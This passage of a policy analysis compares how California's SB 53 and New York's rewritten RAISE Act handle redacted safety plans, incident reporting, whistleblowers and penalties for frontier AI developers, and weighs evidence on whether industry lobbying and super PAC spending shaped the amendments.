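SB 53 can protect whistleblowers before any harm occurs. A covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the disclosure rules. A table in a San Francisco Public Press article overstates the limits of the law by listing whistleblowers as "Not protected" before harm occurs. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the paper that an employee would need "a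 crystal ball" and demonstrable proof of the damage. The danger must be very large, but the employee needs only a reasonable belief that it exists.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, another sponsor, defended the narrower protection partly on commercial grounds. He told the paper that more people might use the protection unfairly if too many qualified, and that the sponsors took the companies' concern for their trade secrets seriously. But the July text protected reports to officials or inside the company, not disclosures to newspapers, and the public-records exemption already covered employees' reports to the attorney general. Gandhi's point about unfair use is stronger, because even a confidential complaint can take up a company's time and lead to legal fees.

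### False statements made in good faith

The July text prohibited materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with no exception for honest mistakes. Suppose a scoring error led the fictional developer to publish 52 when the true score was 63, above its danger threshold of 60. The developer would have broken the July rule even if it had checked its work carefully. The law excuses the developer if it acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. It could hardly claim good faith if it repeated the 52 after finding the error.

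This is probably the least harmful of the cuts. Testing AI models is difficult, and a company that risked a penalty for every honest error would have had a reason to publish fewer numbers, so the exception may even lead to fuller reports. However, the attorney general must now consider what the company believed and whether that belief was reasonable, and the evidence for both is mostly in the company's own files.

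### Who must disclose and what withholding costs

Under the July amendments, a company with a frontier model and $300 million in revenue would have had to publish a safety plan. It now has to publish only a short report that covers items such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not catastrophic risk. In September lawmakers restored one duty for such companies, to report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers. The higher revenue threshold may not have exempted any company yet, since the five companies that the Public Press counted as covered earn billions.

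For those five, the lower penalty matters more. A fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the threshold. A developer could black out a passage in its plan without a valid reason and accept the fine if it thought the passage was worth more than $1 million to a rival, though a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, who criticised other cuts, thought even a low fine sends companies a message.

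The trade groups still considered $1 million excessive for what might be a "paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. Lawmakers did not agree. Such a period would have let a developer redact too much, wait for the attorney general to object, and then restore the text without paying a penalty.

### The case for the cuts

The best argument for a narrower list of incidents is that it prevents false alarms. Read literally, the July text required a report whenever an employee opened a file of model weights without permission, even if the model was harmless. A small office could miss a serious theft among many such reports. However, lawmakers could have avoided this by requiring reports of theft only when it materially increased catastrophic risk, the condition they used for deception. SB 1047 had a similar condition for stolen weights. The sponsors had already described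 the broader list as "tightly defined" in their letter of support.

Woodside told the Public Press that transparency rules are "evidence-generating policy" that can help lawmakers target later regulation. This is a good reason to pass SB 53, but also to require reports of near misses. Catastrophes are rare, so most of the evidence about how they might happen will come from thefts and losses of control that did not hurt anyone.

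Supporters also had to consider Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 the year before. At the September hearing, Adam Billen of Encode said the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The bill had strong support in the legislature. The broader July version left committee with no votes against it, and the final bill passed the Assembly by 59 to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8. A weaker law is easy to defend because another veto would have left the public and the state with none of these disclosures, but it is unclear which of the cuts were needed to win Newsom's signature.

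Rosenberg replied that if this is the only AI safety law California ever signs, "it's nowhere near good enough". Supporters could answer that it is easier to strengthen an existing law than to pass a new one. Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update SB 53.

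## The rewriting of the RAISE Act (New York, June 2025 to March 2026)

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53. The bill would have let two state agencies request a developer's safety plan and read nearly all of it, a right that California's law left out. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only after lawmakers agreed to replace most of it with California's text, which removed that right. The public did better out of the rewrite than the state did, at least on paper. New York also gained an office that may be able to restore some of the lost access by issuing rules.

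### The bill of June 2025

The Assembly's version, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces, applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Before deploying such a model, a company had to publish its safety plan with "appropriate redactions". Lawmakers defined these as "redactions to a safety and security protocol that a developer may make when necessary" to do one of five things:

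1. "protect public safety to the extent the developer can reasonably predict such risks";
2. "protect trade secrets";
3. "prevent the release of confidential information as required by state or federal law";
4. "protect employee or customer privacy";
5. "prevent the release of information otherwise controlled by state or federal law".

The two grounds about state and federal law overlap a good deal. Lawmakers may have meant the last one to cover information such as export-controlled technical data.

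The developer had to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services without waiting for a request. If either office asked, the developer had to give it access to the plan "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law". The developer could therefore redact passages from the public copy to protect trade secrets or public safety, but could not withhold them from the state on those grounds.

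Unlike SB 53, the bill did not require developers to explain their redactions. It also had no public-records exemption for the full plan. If a journalist had requested a plan that the attorney general had obtained, the office could have withheld it only under the general exceptions in New York's public-records law. One of those exceptions covers trade secrets, but a developer might still have preferred SB 1047, which expressly exempted the attorney general's copy.

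A developer that redacted too much faced worse consequences than in California. The bill prohibited knowing "omissions" that made a document materially misleading, as well as false statements. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, or ask a court for an injunction. An injunction could presumably have forced the company to restore the redacted text.

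The fictional developer would have had to describe its virology test in detail, so the threshold of 60 would probably have appeared in the published plan. It could have blacked out the line about its model weights on public-safety grounds, and the names of the two engineers to protect their privacy. The attorney general could have read all of that on request. But the score of 52 belonged in the company's test records, which it had to keep but did not have to publish or file, so neither the public nor the attorney general had a right to see it.

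Lawmakers had already removed one potential outside reader, the third-party auditor, before the bill passed. An earlier version required yearly third-party audits. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) objected in its *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025), dated 9 June, that there was not yet an adequate industry of such auditors. The version that passed on 12 June has no audit requirement.

### How the governor rewrote it

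According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, New York lawmakers traditionally hold a bill that both houses have passed until the governor asks for it, and she can wait until the end of the year if the bill is controversial. In 2023, Governor Hochul waited from June until 22 December to request a bill banning non-compete agreements, and then vetoed it.

The governor can also ask for a chapter amendment. She and the sponsors agree on changes, she signs the original bill, and legislative leaders introduce a second bill to make the changes. The sponsors have a strong reason to agree, because she may otherwise veto the bill.

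This procedure leaves little for outsiders to read. The bargaining takes place after the committees have finished with the original bill and before the second bill exists, so the two sides can exchange drafts privately, without a hearing or a staff analysis to explain who wanted each change. For SB 53, by contrast, an Assembly committee published a list of the changes made to satisfy opponents. Most of what outsiders know about Hochul's first draft comes from people who had seen it and spoke to reporters.

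According to those people, in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, Hochul crossed out the whole RAISE Act in December and substituted text that was nearly identical to SB 53. One person familiar with the talks listed what had gone:

- the requirement for detailed safety standards that reasonably reduce the risk of harm;
- the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of harm;
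- the duty to report security incidents;
- requirements that would have applied to future foreign models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The same person said that the rules on disclosing catastrophic risk had become weaker. The list omits the state's access to unredacted plans, although copying the text of SB 53 would have removed that access too.

Hochul had 10 days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill, veto it or settle on amendments. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says she reportedly threatened to veto it if lawmakers would not accept California's text. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* reports that she at first treated her draft as her best offer. The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, then negotiated some stronger provisions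 back in.

She signed the original bill on 19 December. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes part of her approval message, in which she objected that the bill would impose broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". She described the agreed changes as clarifications, including new requirements to publish safety plans with standardised criteria. The June bill already required developers to publish their plans, so only the criteria were new. In the quoted passage, she gives no reason for ending the state's access to the full text.

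The Assembly's amending bill, A9449, followed on 6 January 2026, and its Senate companion, S8828, on 8 January. The Assembly passed the Senate bill on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The rewritten Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The June text was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, which would have been 19 March 2026. The act that postponed it became law eight days later. On a literal reading, the original RAISE Act was in force for about a week, during which the attorney general could have asked for complete safety plans. This is mostly a curiosity, since both houses had already passed the replacement.

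### The two versions compared

| | Passed in June 2025 | Signed in March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grounds for redaction | Public safety, trade secrets, confidentiality required by law, employee or customer privacy, other information controlled by law | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with federal or state law |
| Test | "Necessary" | "Necessary" |
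| Explanation to readers | None | Character and justification of each redaction, as far as the reasons for it permit |
| Keeping the original | While a model is deployed, plus five years | Five years |
| Unredacted access | Attorney general and homeland security division on request, except where federal law requires redaction | No express right for anyone |
| Public-records exemption | None | Incident reports and reports on internal-use risk |
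| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it is demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The new redaction clause matches SB 53's nearly word for word. It would probably lead to redactions similar to those under the June bill, although it lists different grounds. Under the June bill, a company could already have cited public safety to hide most details of its security, and under the new clause it can still hide personal information if a privacy law requires it. The new clause drops the June bill's rule that public-safety redactions must concern risks the developer could reasonably predict, but the "necessary" test should limit redactions in much the same way.

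The New York State Senate also dropped the definition of a trade secret. This matters a little more in New York than in California, because New York has never adopted the uniform statute that most states use for their definitions. A judge would have to rely on the state's case law or on federal law, and under either would consider how easily others could obtain the information. A refusal rate that any rival can measure would therefore still be a weak candidate for trade secret protection, but a company and the attorney general could now spend longer arguing about which definition applies.

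The duty to explain redactions clearly benefits the public. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) paraphrases it as a duty to describe redactions "where possible", which suggests that some explanations will be short.

The bigger gain is that developers must now also publish a transparency report with each new model, whereas the June bill required them to publish only the safety plan. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. The fictional developer would therefore have to tell the public something about the test on which its model scored 52, though perhaps not the score. A developer that materially changes its safety plan must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. The June bill required developers to publish the new version but not to justify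 the change.

Under the rewritten act, the state will receive regular summaries of any assessments of risk from models in internal use, which the June bill did not provide for. But it loses access to the full safety plan on request, and developers will report far fewer incidents to it.

The June version of the bill defined an incident as either an actual critical harm or one of four kinds of event that gave "demonstrable evidence" of a greater risk of critical harm. These events were autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, theft or escape of model weights, critical failure of controls, and unauthorised use. Among trade associations, BSA (2025) called the reporting scheme "vague and unworkable", and CTA thought it would make developers track theoretical incidents. The criticism was reasonable for autonomous behaviour, since AI agents constantly take small steps that nobody asked for,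 and it is not obvious which of them are evidence of danger. It was weaker for stolen weights, but California's definition removed most of that category as well.

The public also lost a possible way to read incident reports. Under the June bill, journalists could have requested them, and the state would have needed a general exception to refuse. The reports are now exempt from such requests. From 2028, the new office will send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.

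Lawmakers seem to have made a small mistake in the exemption for reports on internal-use risk. They exempted reports made "pursuant to" section 1421, which covers published documents, but the duty to send summaries to the state is in section 1422. A journalist could argue that the summaries are therefore not exempt. A court would more likely decide that lawmakers meant to exempt them, because another clause requires the office to let developers submit them confidentially.

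### Who may read the unredacted plan

No state body keeps an express right to the unredacted plan. The attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to publish "a compliant document", and could then demand the missing text as evidence, much as in California. The attorney general also has a general power to issue subpoenas when investigating repeated or persistent illegality in business, and the Act does not change existing remedies. Both routes require someone to suspect a violation first, whereas under the June bill an official could have asked for the plan without suspecting one.

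The new office, part of the Department of Financial Services, is more likely to get the plans routinely. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the office and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement must name the company's main owners and a contact person for official inquiries. It must also contain "all the information required by the office", which might cover more than ownership and addresses. A developer that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day.

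Section 1429 is more promising because it lets the office adopt rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting or publication requirements if these would help safety and transparency. Lawmakers' examples include information after an incident and "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office".

The rewritten act does not specify whether the office can require a developer's unredacted plan, but the office would probably have the better argument that it can. The redaction clause covers only documents that a developer publishes, not those it sends to the state. A redacted plan is also already on the company's website, so requiring the company to send the same file to the office would achieve almost nothing. A developer might argue that lawmakers had just repealed a right to unredacted plans and cannot have meant to let an office restore it.

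Developers could fairly object to such a rule, though, because the public-records exemption does not mention safety plans and the office would have to protect them under the general exceptions. Companies would probably ask for an express exemption before handing over complete plans, and lawmakers would have good reason to grant it.

Until the office makes such a rule, New York's specialist regulator can read only the public version of the main document it supervises. SB 1047's abandoned Frontier Model Division would have received every plan in full. The Department of Financial Services already enforces cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers, so it has some practice at keeping companies' secrets, which may help.

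### Where New York went beyond California

The best-known difference is that developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe it has. The June bill had almost the same trigger as the final version, but it went further because it counted more events as incidents. City & State instead reports that the June bill went a little further by covering threats that companies believed to be imminent.

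The sponsors also won two small wording changes in the rules for safety plans. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" subjects such as danger thresholds, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. In New York, the fictional developer might have to publish its threshold of 60, or black it out and give a reason. A company is unlikely to write a separate plan for each state, so Californians may benefit from the stricter wording too.

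New York gives its officials more control over internal-use summaries than California does. A developer that wants to send them less often than every three months needs the New York office to agree to the schedule, whereas in California it only has to choose a reasonable one. The New York office may pass the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. When it shares a report, it "may" consider the risk to trade secrets and security, while Californian officials must "strongly consider" it. New York requires its staff to take "reasonable" precautions with the summaries, while California requires "necessary" ones.

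New York did not copy California's clause protecting whistleblowers. The state's labour law already protects workers who report violations of law or serious dangers to public safety, so the difference in protection may be smaller than it looks.

Several changes in the rewrite did not concern confidentiality but will still affect how much outsiders learn about AI companies. The rewrite dropped the ban on deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have forced companies to decide which risks were unreasonable. It also changed the test for who must publish a safety plan from spending on computing to revenue, so a well-funded company with little revenue is exempt. Such a company must still publish the short transparency report and report critical safety incidents. The sponsors had hoped the old test would cover Chinese developers, according to City & State.

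### What industry groups wrote about secrecy

Trade secrets do not come up once in seven letters and statements that opponents published between 12 May and 17 June 2025. The groups wrote about other things:

- In R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a joint letter, Chamber of Progress, BSA, CCIA, SIIA, NetChoice and four other signatories objected to audits, liability for misuse by third parties, compliance costs and the bill's reach beyond New York.
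- Venture capitalists, in a letter that Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025) reproduces, warned about audits, liability and damage to open-source developers.
- CCIA (2025) added that the bill would void contract terms in which users accept liability. The version that passed has no such clause, but in a statement on 17 June CCIA (2025) still complained that it would ban standard legal protections.
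- CTA wrote about the bill's scope, open models and the shortage of auditors.
- AI Alliance (2025), a group that includes IBM and Meta, called the safety plan "layers of busy work" and predicted that open models would leave the state.

The other two come closer to the subject. BSA said on 13 June that making developers publish their safety plans would create "a roadmap for bad actors to exploit". This security argument counts against publishing the plans, but not against giving them to the attorney general. It also doesn't address the redaction clause, which let developers black out anything that would help an attacker, if they could reasonably predict the danger. BSA could have argued that attackers can combine harmless-looking details in ways nobody predicts, which would have been a decent objection to limiting redactions to predictable dangers. Lawmakers later removed that limit.

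NetChoice objected to disclosure on constitutional grounds. In *NetChoice NY RAISE Act Veto Request*, Hedger (2025) told Hochul that requiring companies to describe how they reduce the risk of critical harm would compel speech. He relied on a 2024 case in which a federal appeals court treated a California requirement to give opinions about a website's potential harms as compelled speech. This objection applies whether or not the information is secret, so no redaction clause could satisfy it. It also covers the duty to write the plan, so it might have kept information from the state as well as the public.

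Neither TechNet nor an individual frontier developer wrote any of the seven texts. Tech:NYC, which the National Law Review describes as representing Google and Meta, urged a veto. In June, Tech:NYC (2025) said bills including the RAISE Act would squander New York's lead in AI. When Hochul signed the bill in December, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed its alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy".

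Companies' public silence on trade secrets is a little surprising. They had little reason to object to publishing their plans, because the bill let them redact trade secrets under a broad definition. But it also let two agencies read the complete plan and did not exempt that copy from public-records requests, which gave lobbyists a strong argument for confidentiality. Companies may have made that argument in private, where most of the December bargaining took place.

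Axios reports that AI companies and startups had been urging Hochul to bring the bill closer to SB 53. They may not have needed to mention secrecy, because asking for the same rules in two states is a reasonable request about cost. But matching SB 53 also meant that developers would not have to provide unredacted access, keep replicable test records or report a theft that had not yet injured anyone.

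### An academic objection to trade-secret redactions

While Hochul was still considering the bill, *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) criticised the redaction clauses in four state bills, including SB 53 and the June RAISE text. Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, thinks that companies need trade secret protection but that these bills put no limit on it.

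His first concern is legal redactions. If a company invented an efficient safety test that any rival could copy once it knew the basic idea, the company could black out the entire test, and the public could not judge whether it works. His second concern is doubtful trade-secret claims. Almost anything valuable and secret might be a trade secret, and often only a court can settle the question, so a company has a strong incentive to redact first.

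He proposed two remedies. The first would bar companies from citing trade secrecy to withhold information the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the company manages them. The second would require developers to submit their redactions, with reasons, to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the company's side.

Hattingh considered the attorney general's access in New York a check on overclaiming, though a weak one, because nobody had to use it and the bill specified no next step. He also wrote that all four bills required companies to justify their redactions, but the June RAISE text did not. The March text adds that duty but removes the attorney general's access. This is a poor trade for the state, even if justifications help readers spot omissions, because an attorney general who doubts a justification can no longer simply ask to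 see the redacted text. Lawmakers adopted neither of Hattingh's remedies.

Hattingh also fears that if states now promise AI companies unlimited protection, a future legislature will find it harder and more expensive to demand more disclosure. Trade secrets are property, and under the Fifth Amendment the government must pay for property it takes. Whether forced publication counts as a taking depends largely on what the company could reasonably expect when it handed over the information. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court protected data that Monsanto had given a federal agency under a promise of secrecy, but not data it supplied later without such a promise.

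New York has since repeated that promise in California's words, which makes his concern somewhat stronger. But the new office's power to consider further publication requirements weakens it, because under section 1429 a company can hardly be sure that the list of public documents will never grow.

### The sponsors' defence and the critics' case

Gounardes told City & State that tech and venture capital had tried "to literally write their own AI safety laws" and that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country". Bores argued that the deal "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". Their claim holds up fairly well against SB 53, because New York's law sets a much shorter reporting deadline, requires more detailed safety plans, and lets a regulator add to the rules without a new act. Gounardes and Bores were also bargaining with a governor who could have vetoed the whole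 bill.

Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, an opinion piece in favour of the Act, argues that AI companies know their own best practices better than regulators do but will race to the bottom without enforcement. Compared with the original bill, the final Act has penalties a tenth as large and gives the attorney general less material to review when deciding whether to enforce it.

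A week before the signing, parents urged Hochul in Tech Oversight Project's *Parents Letter to Gov Hochul* (2025) to sign the bill as passed, because it gave the public "visibility" into what the largest companies were doing about safety. They warned that companies would otherwise be free to keep "critical failures hidden". In Tech Oversight Project's *New York Parents, Young People Mount Final Push* (2025), the group's director, Sacha Haworth, accused technology companies of refusing to take basic responsibility.

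The parents were probably wrong about visibility in general, since the final Act will give the public more documents than the June bill would have, with reasons for the gaps in them. They were closer to right about failures. If a company's safeguards broke down badly but nobody was hurt, the June bill would often have required the company to tell the state within 72 hours. Under the final Act, it may not have to tell anyone unless its model deceived it in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

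## Whether lobbying caused the changes

Lobbying probably caused several of the edits to SB 1047 and SB 53, and it probably helped persuade Governor Hochul to replace the RAISE Act with California's text. It is much less clear whether anyone lobbied to end New York officials' access to unredacted safety plans. Lawmakers and governors negotiated most of these edits in private, so the public evidence consists of letters, a few remarks by participants, and similarities in wording.

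### Four signs that a request caused an edit

A bill may match a lobbyist's request because the drafter had the same idea or copied it from somewhere else. Lobbying becomes a more likely cause if:

1. someone made the request in writing before the edit;
2. the edit shares wording with the request, preferably wording that two people would be unlikely to choose independently;
3. a participant has said that the request led to the edit;
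4. no other explanation fits as well.

The first sign is weak by itself, because companies and trade groups ask for many changes, some of which lawmakers would have made anyway. Refused requests are also evidence, and lawmakers refused several from the trade groups over SB 53.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, but did not test whether the comments changed any rules. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that companies get their way by giving regulators large amounts of technical material, at least through public comments.

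Some of the other studies that Tran and colleagues review find that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules, but large computational studies find weak links at best between what commenters request and what the rules contain. In one analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. However, federal agencies must consider the comments they receive, and they publish most of them. A state senator negotiating a bill has no such duty, so lobbyists could have more influence on the bill and leave less evidence of it.

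### Anthropic's 2024 requests and the 2025 law

Three of Anthropic's requests from July 2024, which were about SB 1047, match terms of the law that Newsom signed 14 months later.

| Anthropic's request | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a redacted plan and keep a copy for five years | Adopted, but keep the original while the model is available, plus five years | Adopted | Adopted |
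| Allow 15 days to report an incident, up from 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Some contractors protected | Contractors protected | Contractors left out |

SB 53 also matches other positions Anthropic took. Anthropic wanted the definition of critical harm to exclude military and intelligence operations that served US national security, and SB 53 excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. Anthropic also opposed a new AI regulator and state standards for the content of safety plans, and SB 53 has neither.

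The comparison shows that Anthropic wanted these terms well before SB 53 contained them, and the company had a chance to press for them again when it gave Wiener's office technical help with the bill. But the shared wording is weak evidence that lobbying caused the changes, because redactions, five-year retention periods and 15-day deadlines are common in legislation, and each has its own history.

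Wiener's staff could have copied the provision for a redacted plan from SB 1047, in which case any influence dates from 2024. There is good evidence of influence that year. On 15 August 2024, Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments", though not everything Anthropic had requested, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. In Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*, he said he believed he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic "and many others in the industry". He did not mention the redaction clause in either remark. The retention period in SB 53 is closer to the one in Anthropic's letter than to the one in SB 1047. Someone may have gone back to the letter, or may only have wanted a simpler rule.

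The 15-day reporting limit may reflect lobbying, since lawmakers refused a request for it in 2024 and it reappeared a year later. But Californian drafters could have borrowed it from the EU's AI Act, which sets 15 days as its general limit for reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems. The trade groups were not responsible for the figure, because it was already in the bill when they wrote in July 2025, and they complained that it was too inflexible.

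SB 53 still protected contractors in July 2025, so Anthropic's letter had not persuaded lawmakers to drop that protection. They dropped it in September, and the Assembly's privacy committee listed this among the changes made for the bill's opponents, but it listed Anthropic as a supporter. Another company or trade group may have made the request, or Anthropic may have repeated its request privately.

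Two events between the letter and the law also weaken the inference. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 gave the sponsors a reason to accept milder terms, whoever had first proposed them. His working group then recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which explains why SB 53 covers these subjects, but not why lawmakers enacted narrow versions. The group suggested that lawmakers might protect whistleblowers who report activities beyond violations of the law, and it emphasised independent evaluation, but lawmakers left out contractors and dropped the audits.

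SB 53 also contains no rule on shared liability for catastrophes, which Anthropic had called the core of its 2024 proposal. The company probably influenced some of the law's terms, but it is hard to argue that it dictated the bill.

### What the people involved have said

The most useful official account is the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2025) list of changes made "to address opposition concerns". The list is good evidence that opposition mattered, but it doesn't identify who asked for which change. For example, it includes the higher revenue threshold, which relieved smaller developers of most duties. Yet in a letter quoted in the same document, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet objected to exempting smaller developers, arguing that companies such as DeepSeek can also build dangerous models. Other opponents may have wanted the higher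 threshold.

At least one edit came after a lawmaker's own objection. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked Wiener at a hearing why a catastrophe had to involve 100 people, and lawmakers later cut the number to 50, which made the law stricter.

Wiener's office described who took part in discussions about the changes but did not say who had asked for which ones. His communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, and that Wiener had held discussions with TechNet. Wiener said on 17 September, days after the final votes, that he could not recall many of the details. When the Public Press asked who had been involved in individual edits, a spokesperson answered, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions."

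Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published in early September 2025, reports that companies opposed to SB 53 were complaining, mostly in Wiener's office, that the bill would create needless paperwork, reveal trade secrets and add to a patchwork of state laws. The article does not name the companies or its source. Still, it is the best public evidence that lobbying led to the provision making the internal-use assessments confidential, which appeared in the bill on 5 September.

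In New York, Senator Gounardes was more forthcoming, telling the San Francisco Public Press that "we felt a lot of pressure from the VC community" during the talks on the chapter amendment. He said Andreessen Horowitz and industry groups used a "tag-team approach" to disparage the bill. He also confirmed that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach and that the sponsors "could not get them to see our point of view".

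Gounardes had a reason to blame investors, since he was explaining why he had accepted a weaker law. He also described pressure in general and did not say that anyone had objected to officials reading unredacted plans. His account does suggest that the pressure worked through the governor's office. If the sponsors were resisting changes and the governor's office was insisting on them, lobbyists needed to persuade only the governor.

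Letters to legislators are a particularly poor guide to what happened in New York. Of the 79 letters legislators received about the original RAISE Act, 73 supported it, according to the San Francisco Public Press, yet the bill was still changed.

### The records request and what interviews can add

The San Francisco Public Press tried to find out more about SB 53 by asking Wiener for documents about his contacts with industry representatives while he was revising the bill. He did not respond, and officials in the Legislature declined to release the documents. California's Legislative Open Records Act exempts lawmakers' correspondence from disclosure. The refusal is no evidence of wrongdoing, because the exemption applies whatever the letters contain. But it means that the public cannot check whether a company supplied the wording of an edit. (By contrast, Tran and colleagues could use the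 federal Freedom of Information Act to request comments that agencies had not published.)

Researchers have used interviews to study lobbying that happens in secret. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 about regulatory capture, which they define as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. In 15 interviews, experts identified agenda-setting, or shaping which issues policymakers consider, as a channel for that influence. Advocacy came up in 13, the capture of academic research in 10 and information management in nine.

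Information management matters most for confidentiality. Officials who cannot read a company's test results depend on what the company chooses to tell them, which gives the company an advantage when officials write the next law. A confidentiality exemption can therefore result from lobbying and also help later lobbying.

The interviews are less useful for judging individual edits. They took place before the main negotiations over all four texts, and the researchers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured US policy on these models.

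*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways companies can capture regulation into 27 mechanisms and counts 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common argument for light regulation in these articles was that regulation stifles innovation, which opponents of the RAISE Act also argued. The count depends on what journalists choose to cover, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how far capture occurs.

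### What the money was for

Most of the reported money went to elections, and none of the published figures is for lobbying on confidentiality alone.

Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying to influence SB 53, according to the San Francisco Public Press, which cites state lobbying records. In California, companies normally report their total lobbying spending and list the bills they lobbied on, so the figure may include work on other bills. The Public Press gives no comparable figure for OpenAI, Google or Meta. OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with links to the Democratic Party over the previous year, according to an August 2025 Politico report cited by Transformer.

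Leading the Future, a super PAC that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, is far larger. Fortune (2025) reported at its launch on 26 August 2025 that its backers were putting $100 million into supporting AI-friendly politicians. The super PAC raised $50.3 million that year, according to NOTUS's review of its Federal Election Commission filing, and another $25 million from January to March 2026, according to a later filing (Leading the Future, 2026). Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the network has claimed a higher total of more than $140 million. The difference may include pledges, or money for an affiliated non-profit that does not have to disclose its donors.

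Almost all of the disclosed money came from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. The network mainly seeks a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The network has spent $37.3 million on 50 races in the 2026 elections. Its largest single expense was $8.2 million to oppose Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the Assembly, who was running for Congress.

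The dates allow for some influence in both states. Andreessen and Horowitz made their first donations to the super PAC on 22 August 2025, a week before the first round of cuts to SB 53. The super PAC launched before both rounds, although the San Francisco Public Press says the lobbyists set it up after they had finished in California. A super PAC can also influence politicians before it spends anything, because they know it might spend against them. The super PAC's affiliate Think Big released the first advertisement attacking Bores in the week that Hochul sent her rewrite to the sponsors. The attack does not seem to have worked on Bores, who kept bargaining for stronger provisions, but Hochul may have noticed it.

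Meta put $65 million into two super PACs, according to a Politico report cited by the San Francisco Public Press. They mostly supported candidates in California who favour the technology industry and opposed AI legislation that Meta considered burdensome.

The American Innovators Network, a group that Andreessen Horowitz supports, ran a much smaller campaign directly against the RAISE Act. It spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements in the weeks before Hochul's December deadline and told New Yorkers by text message that the bill would destroy jobs and stifle innovation. This argument was against the whole bill and had nothing to do with redactions.

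Hochul received campaign money from both sides. Dayen, an editor at *The American Prospect*, reported that the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and the trade group Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for her. Bores co-hosted another on 3 October, which raised nearly $250,000. Dayen's sources suggested that she had delayed her decision to raise as much as possible from both camps. She chose California's text, which Tech:NYC wanted, but the donations alone don't show why.

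### Other explanations

The sponsors in both states had to consider whether the governor would veto their bills. This explains why they accepted the changes, but not why the governors wanted these particular ones. Companies also lobbied the governors, so the veto threat may be how the lobbying worked and should not count as a fully separate cause.

Hochul may have copied California's SB 53 because companies can comply more cheaply with one set of rules than with two. The provisions New York took from SB 53 match it by about 95%, according to the San Francisco Public Press, which suggests that the shared wording came from that law rather than from a lobbyist's letter.

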